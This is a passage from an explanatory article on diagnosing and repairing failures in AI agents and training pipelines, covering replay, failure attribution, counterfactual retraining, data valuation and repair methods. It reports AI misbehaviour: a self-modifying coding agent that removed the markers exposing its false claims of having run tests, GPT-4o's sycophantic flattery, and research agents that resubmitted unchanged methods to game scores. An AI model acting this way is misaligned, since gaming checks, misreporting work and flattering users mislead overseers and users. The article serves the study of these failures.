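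A replay can mislead if it doesn't restore everything that affected the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving an agent's environment at 24 points and restoring five copies of each. They used a fixed list of actions instead of a language model, to exclude the model's randomness. The environment made either 5% or 20% of tool calls fail at random.

The five copies matched one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one. The saved copies did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the problem. When the researchers saved and restored the position as well, every difference disappeared.

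The final grade was the same in every case, so a developer who compared only the grades would have missed the differences. An investigator should therefore first replay the run without any edits and compare the replay with the original step by step. For models on a company's servers, where exact repetition may be impossible, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing many edited replays with many unedited ones.

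### How well people and models find the faulty step

Replays would be much quicker if someone could find the mistake by reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The goal is to identify the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that took it.

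Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes on each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and sometimes disagreed about these cases until they had discussed them. Language models did much worse. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. One method had a model choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. This resembles the search through the notes, but no replay tests the model's choices.

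Later methods are better, though still unreliable. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the right step in 46.0% of logs from automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of logs from a hand-crafted team, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. On TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, *ReCast* (2026) reports 35.69% and 27.04% for two kinds of system. The same method scored 84.05% on another benchmark, AFTraj-2K, so a high score on one set of logs is weak evidence of a high score on another.

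Naming the agent that made a mistake is easier than naming the step, and a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on the hand-crafted logs of Who&When, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.77% of the time but the right step only 6.90%. The position of the mistake can also inflate scores. If most of the labelled mistakes come early, a program that always picks an early step will score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves on guesses based on position alone.

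These methods are more useful for making a shortlist than for identifying a single step. On the TraceElephant logs, ReCast's first choice was right 35.69% of the time, but its top five included the labelled step 78.04% of the time. An investigator can correct each of the five steps in turn and replay the rest of the run.

Counting the labels that a model assigns to many failures can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in a collection of attacks on agents had arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used this route, so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, the study that introduced MAST, a well-known list of agent failures, found that agents often fail to verify their work even in successful runs. A fault that is common in failed runs is therefore worth suspecting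 only if it is less common in successful ones.

### CARE

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for diagnosing errors in the customer service of a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The company wants to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, which it repeatedly retrains on the model's failures. But when a customer gets a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the written instructions or a tool. If a tool is broken, retraining would teach the model to work around it.

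A model from outside the company first looks for failures, and a separate reviewer has to confirm them. Neither sees which version of the model wrote the answer or how other judges scored it. For each confirmed failure, the system assembles an evidence package with

- the complete conversation and the results of all tool calls
- the instructions, prompt and tool definitions that the model had, and recent changes to them
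- how well the training data covered similar situations
- the version of the judge that reported the failure.

The system then replays the case where feasible, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. Suppose the agent promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow. If the failure stops only when another model is used, the model is the likely cause. But the failure might also stop when an ambiguous sentence in the policy is rewritten. In that case, the first model misread a sentence that another model understood, but clearer wording would also have prevented the error, so it would be arbitrary to blame only the model or only the policy.

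CARE keeps several causes in such cases, and it records the cause as "unknown" if the replays cannot isolate one. A recent change to the instructions isn't enough to show that they caused a failure, and a lack of similar training examples isn't enough to explain a model's error. Only failures that CARE attributes to the model go into the model's training data, while engineers repair the tools and instructions.

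To turn a failure into a training example, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. If a tool made the first mistake, the case goes to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, because by then the model was working with false information. The corrected reply can use only what the model could have known at the time. In one case, a tool had returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction can remove this claim but must not add an order status that became known later. Before training, the system reruns the model on the same input to test whether the error recurs.

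Over five rounds of retraining, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customers were about as satisfied with the new model as with GPT-5.4. These results don't show that the diagnoses were right, because the company also changed the surrounding software between versions, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the system identified the correct cause.

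A low failure rate can also be misleading by itself. When the researchers trained the model on the same corrections with a different method, it had confirmed failures in 1.88% of conversations. But it had learned to hand customers to a human immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

### Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs small language models already in use. The agent sorts logged failures into types and writes new inputs to test whether the model has each suspected weakness. Then it creates corrective examples and retrains the model. It accepts the retrained model only if that model gets at most two previously correct answers wrong on a separate test set.

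The new inputs show whether a failure is part of a pattern, which a single replay cannot do. But they don't necessarily show the cause, since a bad instruction can produce the same pattern as a gap in the model's training. In one experiment, a small model's score on a set of science questions rose from 5.3% to 61.3%, mostly because it learned the required answer format. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew no science. CARE's separate replays are better suited to finding a faulty tool or instruction.

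Pioneer Agent also records the data, settings and score of each training attempt, along with the earlier attempt it built on. Investigators can use this record to find the change after which performance fell. However, the agent sometimes combines changes from several successful attempts, and the combined score doesn't show which changes mattered. The record also includes the agent's explanations of why an attempt worked, which can be as unreliable as other explanations that models write about themselves.

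In seven test scenarios with increasingly noisy failure logs, Pioneer Agent improved the models or left their performance unchanged. Simply retraining on the logs reduced performance by up to 43 points. Diagnosing failures before training on them therefore seems well worth the effort, although these logs were synthetic.

### When a diagnosis becomes training data

If a model diagnoses a failure and also shapes the next training data, training can turn a wrong diagnosis into a learned assumption. The error may be hard to spot later because the training examples will look like sensible corrections.

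*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a system in which one model writes maths questions and another, the solver, trains on labels from its own majority votes. A third model compares a solution that disagrees with the label with one that agrees, and records the first difference in their reasoning as the cause of the error. The question writer then targets the causes that appear most often. Nobody checks the label against the true answer, so when the majority is wrong, the third model could easily record correct reasoning as the cause of an error.

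One of the questions asks for the sum of all solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. If most of the solver's attempts wrongly include −2 and give 1, the attempt that rejects −2 counts as the failure, and the third model might record the cause as "rejects valid solutions". The system would then write more questions of this kind, and the solver would practise accepting false solutions. Once an average of 70% of its attempts agreed on such questions, the system would mark the cause as "mastered". Wei and colleagues note that this status measures agreement, not correctness.

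In their experiments, the diagnoses helped more than they harmed. Without them, label accuracy on 200 questions with answers that people had verified fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. With them, it was 72% in the fifth round. Also discarding questions on which the two leading answers had similar numbers of votes raised this only to 75%. The solver's average score on maths tests peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% in the seventh.

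Developers can limit the damage by recording which diagnosis led to each training example. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, they can remove every example it led to, along with any later diagnoses based on the solver's answers to those examples. They should also check a sample of the diagnoses against verified answers before training.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that edits its own code can leave an unusually clear record of its changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that starts as a simple program with two tools. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive. That version examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The share of software problems the agent solved on the SWE-bench benchmark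 rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model never changed, so the improvement must have come from the code around it.

The Decoder reports that in one test, the agent developed a way to flag its own false claims of having run unit tests, which are small programs that check other code. In some cases, it then deliberately removed the markers that this detection relied on. This made its evaluation look better, although it had not solved the problem.

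The archive can help investigators find the origin of such a change. It records each version's parent, so they can compare the code of the two and see which lines were removed. Even if the line of ancestors contained all 80 new versions, a binary search would find the first one without the markers in at most seven checks, provided that no later version had restored them. But investigators can't tell from the code whether the tests ran, so they also need a command log that the agent cannot edit.

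The first version with a harmful change may not stand out. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some low-scoring ancestors introduced ideas that led to large improvements in their descendants, and a harmful change could probably spread the same way. A change that inflates the score may spread faster, because the system is more likely to choose high-scoring versions as parents. Investigators who find the change need to check every descendant of that version, including those on side branches, because each one started as a copy of its parent's code.

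Some newer agents change their own code during a task, not just between versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools as it works. The log for such an agent has to include each tool's code as it was every time the agent used it, because one saved copy of the program per task would miss changes made along the way.

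## Testing the diagnosis and repairing the system

A suspected cause, such as a batch of mislabelled photographs or a reward that favours goblins, is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. The usual test is counterfactual retraining, which means training again with the suspected cause removed or altered to see whether the behaviour changes. A sound diagnosis should pass four tests:

1. Removing the suspected cause makes the behaviour less common.
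2. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen data does not.
3. Adding the suspected cause to a clean training run produces the behaviour.
4. The diagnosis correctly predicts which new inputs will fail.

Suppose the sky classifier calls thin cloud clear, and the investigator blames 100 photographs that a volunteer mislabelled. Removing them might make the error rarer even if they didn't cause it, because any change to the training data gives a slightly different model. The investigator can check for this by removing 100 random photographs instead and comparing the results. Both the OLMo 2 retraining and Nautiyal's planted-string experiment included a random removal. Adding the mislabelled photographs to a correctly labelled collection shows whether they are enough to cause the error. The investigator can also test the diagnosis on new photographs. If the volunteer mislabelled thin cloud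 only at dusk, the classifier should recognise thin cloud better at noon than at dusk. If it does just as badly at noon, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete, even if removing the mislabelled photographs helped.

In self-training, the retrained model also has to generate its own data again. In the earlier example with *g* = 1.5, the models produced about 7,400 wrong labels over eight rounds. If the investigator removes the original 100 wrong labels but reuses the saved labels from later rounds, nearly all the wrong labels stay in the training data, and the investigator will probably conclude wrongly that the original 100 were not the cause.

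### How many training runs a test takes

Replaying one checkpoint many times measures how much its answers vary, but not how much a retrained model would differ. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining an image generator with a new random seed changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance papers usually report. An uncertainty interval based only on replays is therefore too narrow for comparing two versions of the training data.

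If a behaviour's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of *s*, detecting a difference of *d* takes about this many runs with the suspected cause and the same number without it:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*²

With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting a drop of 3 points takes about seven runs of each kind, and detecting a drop of 1 point takes about 63, so investigators usually test groups of examples. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the individual effects of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The runs in each comparison shared their starting parameters and batch order, but the researchers still averaged over 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

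Noise can also make a good attribution method look bad. Researchers often judge a method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating its predictions with the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how far noise lowers this correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

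Here λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and *R* is the number of runs per subset. The table shows the score a perfect method would get with their values of λ.

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

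Vary and colleagues use two runs per subset to estimate the noise and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs. The correction helps when comparing attribution methods, but an investigator measuring the effect of one particular removal still has to repeat it.

### When a smaller model can stand in

Few developers can retrain a large model 14 times. Developers who know when the behaviour appeared can restart from the checkpoint just before it and repeat only the later training, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. Those who don't know may have to run the test on a smaller model.

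Experiments on small models often work for broad questions about data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared language models of different sizes trained on ten datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although training them took 175 times less compute. Models trained with 370 times less compute were still reliable on four of six test sets, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

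The training settings can also change which dataset looks better in a small test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a collection of web text with a version filtered more strictly for near copies. A small model did better when trained on the original collection, but slightly raising the learning rate reversed the result. With a learning rate far below the usual one, the small model's results put 23 datasets in nearly the same order as those of a carefully tuned model with a billion parameters (rank correlation above 0.95).

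Both studies predict the average loss for whole datasets, which is easier than predicting a particular failure. A small model may be unable to show the behaviour, and a tiny learning rate may change the model too little for the behaviour to appear. Hidden signals like the preference for owls mostly pass between models with the same base model, so a small model from another family probably wouldn't pick them up. It is safest to use the small model to shorten the list of suspected causes, and then test the most likely one on the model that failed.

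### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a model can learn a behaviour from either of two datasets alone. Removing only one leaves the behaviour in place, so each dataset has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both.

The Shapley value divides credit between datasets by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could be added. SHAP divides credit between parts of an input in the same way. The behaviour scores 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Here, either A or B alone is enough to produce it, so whichever is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets one half. The table compares this with two other situations, scored the same way.

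| Measure for A | Only A teaches it | Either A or B is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of adding A alone to a clean run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The leave-one-out effect shows whether removing A alone would fix the problem, and adding A to a clean run shows whether A alone could cause it. The Shapley value divides credit for the whole behaviour between the datasets, but it does not show what removing one of them would do. A's share is one half both when either dataset is enough to cause the behaviour, in which case removing A would change nothing, and when both are needed, in which case removing A would stop the behaviour completely. The other two measures are therefore more useful for planning a repair.

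*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposed the method as a fair way to value data. One of its conditions is that an example gets no credit if it never changes the model's performance. But when many examples are interchangeable, each one's share becomes very small. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves for a simplified model that if any one of *m* examples is enough, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of 1/*m* of the total. If the total is 1, twenty photographs of the same mislabelled cloud would get 0.05 each, so a single photograph with a minor effect of 0.06 would rank above all of them. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in clusters of similar points.

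If one mislabelled photograph leads a self-training model to write nine equivalent labels, the original gets only a tenth of the credit, although it caused the other nine. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) criticises this equal split between originals and duplicates and proposes a version of Data Shapley that accounts for the structure of the data. For example, an investigator could count only the orders in which the original comes before the labels derived from it. The original would then get all the credit, but the investigator would need provenance records.

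*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) notes that the time needed for the exact calculation also grows exponentially with the number of examples. Ten groups have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Investigators can instead sample some of the orders or compare only a few large groups, such as the data from each round. To check two suspected sources of error faster, they can remove both together.

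### Recorded origin, estimated contribution and actual effect

Provenance records don't show how the data affected the model. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded origin of training data with its estimated contribution and with the effect of removing it. They trained a small model on 5,000 artificial tasks to make predictions from tables. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it planted a spurious cue, which the researchers call a shortcut.

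The evaluation used 22 real datasets and measured the model's accuracy by ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the 5% of tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered the average score by 0.013. Removing 5% at random lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003. The estimates therefore agreed with the direction of the actual effects, although four random runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

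The estimates agreed less well with recorded origin, scoring only 0.55 to 0.62 on the same scale when used to pick out the tasks whose origin matched the behaviour. The table shows the results for shortcut tasks. The last column compares removing the highest-ranked shortcut tasks with removing the same number of shortcut tasks at random.

| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to their share of all tasks | Extra loss from removing the highest-ranked ones |
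|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| TRAK, another gradient method | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn ranked the most shortcut tasks near the top, but influence functions were better at finding the ones that mattered. An investigator who judged the methods only by recorded origin would have picked TracIn. For other kinds of origin, the results were mixed or inconclusive. The methods may also do better or worse in a real investigation, because the study looked for data that helped the model, while an investigator looks for data that taught it a fault.

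### The GPT-4o update

Some failures occur only when several changes are combined. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

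Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.4 points. The honest answer leads by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Removing any one of them from the full update would fix the problem, so no single change would be the sole cause. A developer can check for this by training once with all the changes and then once with each change left out, which takes four runs for three changes.

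The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

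OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model with individual changes removed. The explanation is plausible, but it has not passed the tests for a diagnosis. Restoring the old version still worked because that version didn't have the fault.

### Choosing a repair

Developers often need a quick repair to limit the harm and a slower one to remove the cause.

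| Repair | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Outputs wherever the instruction is present | The behaviour returns when the instruction is missing |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All the parameters | The model loses later improvements and may learn the fault again |
| Changed reward | What future training reinforces | The model keeps the habit, and saved rollouts may still teach it |
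| Filtered or relabelled data | What the next model learns | The filter misses some examples, or the new labels teach something else |
| Unlearning or weight edits | Some or all of the current parameters | The behaviour is hidden rather than gone, or other abilities suffer |

An instruction like the one OpenAI used against goblins takes effect immediately, but the cause stays in the model. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the behaviour only if the checkpoint is old enough, and the cause may remain in the data. If the developer returns the sky classifier to round two, when 2.3% of the new labels were wrong, and changes nothing else, the share of wrong labels will be back at 25.6% six rounds later. After rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI also planned to change its training techniques and system prompts and add more guardrails for honesty, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

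Changing the reward or the data addresses the cause more directly, but either can have side effects. A new reward signal can weaken an existing one, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. Switching the labels of preference pairs lowered OLMo 2's maths score.

Unlearning trains the model further to try to cancel the effect of particular examples, for instance by raising its loss on them. Weight edits change selected parameters directly. Neither requires full retraining, but a model that behaves well afterwards may still have the fault, as Vo and colleagues found with the preference for owls. A stricter test is to fine-tune the repaired model briefly on related, harmless data. If the unwanted behaviour quickly returns, the repair probably only suppressed it.

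After any repair, the developer should test the model on the inputs that originally failed and on new inputs of the same kind, and should also test its unrelated abilities. A self-training system also needs at least one more round of training, because the fault may return when the repaired model learns from new data.

### Models trained on the faulty model's outputs

Repairing a model does not repair other models that have learned from its outputs. These can include smaller models that imitate it, reward models trained on its answers, and successors already in training, as GPT-5.5 was in the goblin case.

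The developer first needs a list of every dataset that contains outputs from the faulty checkpoints, and of every model trained on those datasets. Each of these models needs its own test because it may have learned the fault strongly, weakly or not at all. Models that share a base model with the faulty checkpoints need the broadest tests because they can pick up traits from data that looks harmless.

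The developer can often keep some of the data. If the sky classifier went wrong in round three, its labels from then on are suspect, but the photographs are still good. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before the fault, correct the original labels and have the repaired classifier label the photographs again. A language model's solutions are harder to salvage, because the text may contain the fault, but the developer can keep the prompts and generate new solutions. If another company trained on the outputs, the developer may not know about it or have access to the model, so the best it can do is publish which versions were faulty and when.

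### Repair by automated researchers

Some failures can be reduced without a diagnosis. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the test scores to plan the next attempt. An earlier Anthropic project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), similarly used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

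The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

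For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The agents learned from repeated attempts, and their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

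Reducing these failures did not require knowing what caused them. Before each attempt, the agent wrote a short paper that proposed a reason for the failure, but the researchers selected methods by their scores and didn't test the reasons. For deception, the winning agent argued that the model knows the truth but abandons it under pressure, and it trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The best human proposal used the same core method. The agent's argument may describe the model's current behavior well, but it doesn't identify what in its training caused the problem. The method's success is only weak evidence for the argument, since training a model on the right answers could help whatever the cause.

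In a self-training system, the original cause could bring the failure back, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found possible side effects. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agent working on deception had noted this risk, because a model trained to ignore pressure may also learn to ignore legitimate instructions.

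The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Re-evaluating the leading methods with new seeds would make this less effective.

The approach also needs a reliable test for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that when results are hard to check, automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Checking an explanation of a failure is harder than checking whether the failure has been reduced. A benchmark can measure whether a model has become less deceptive, but finding out what made it deceptive still requires retraining it with and without the suspected cause.
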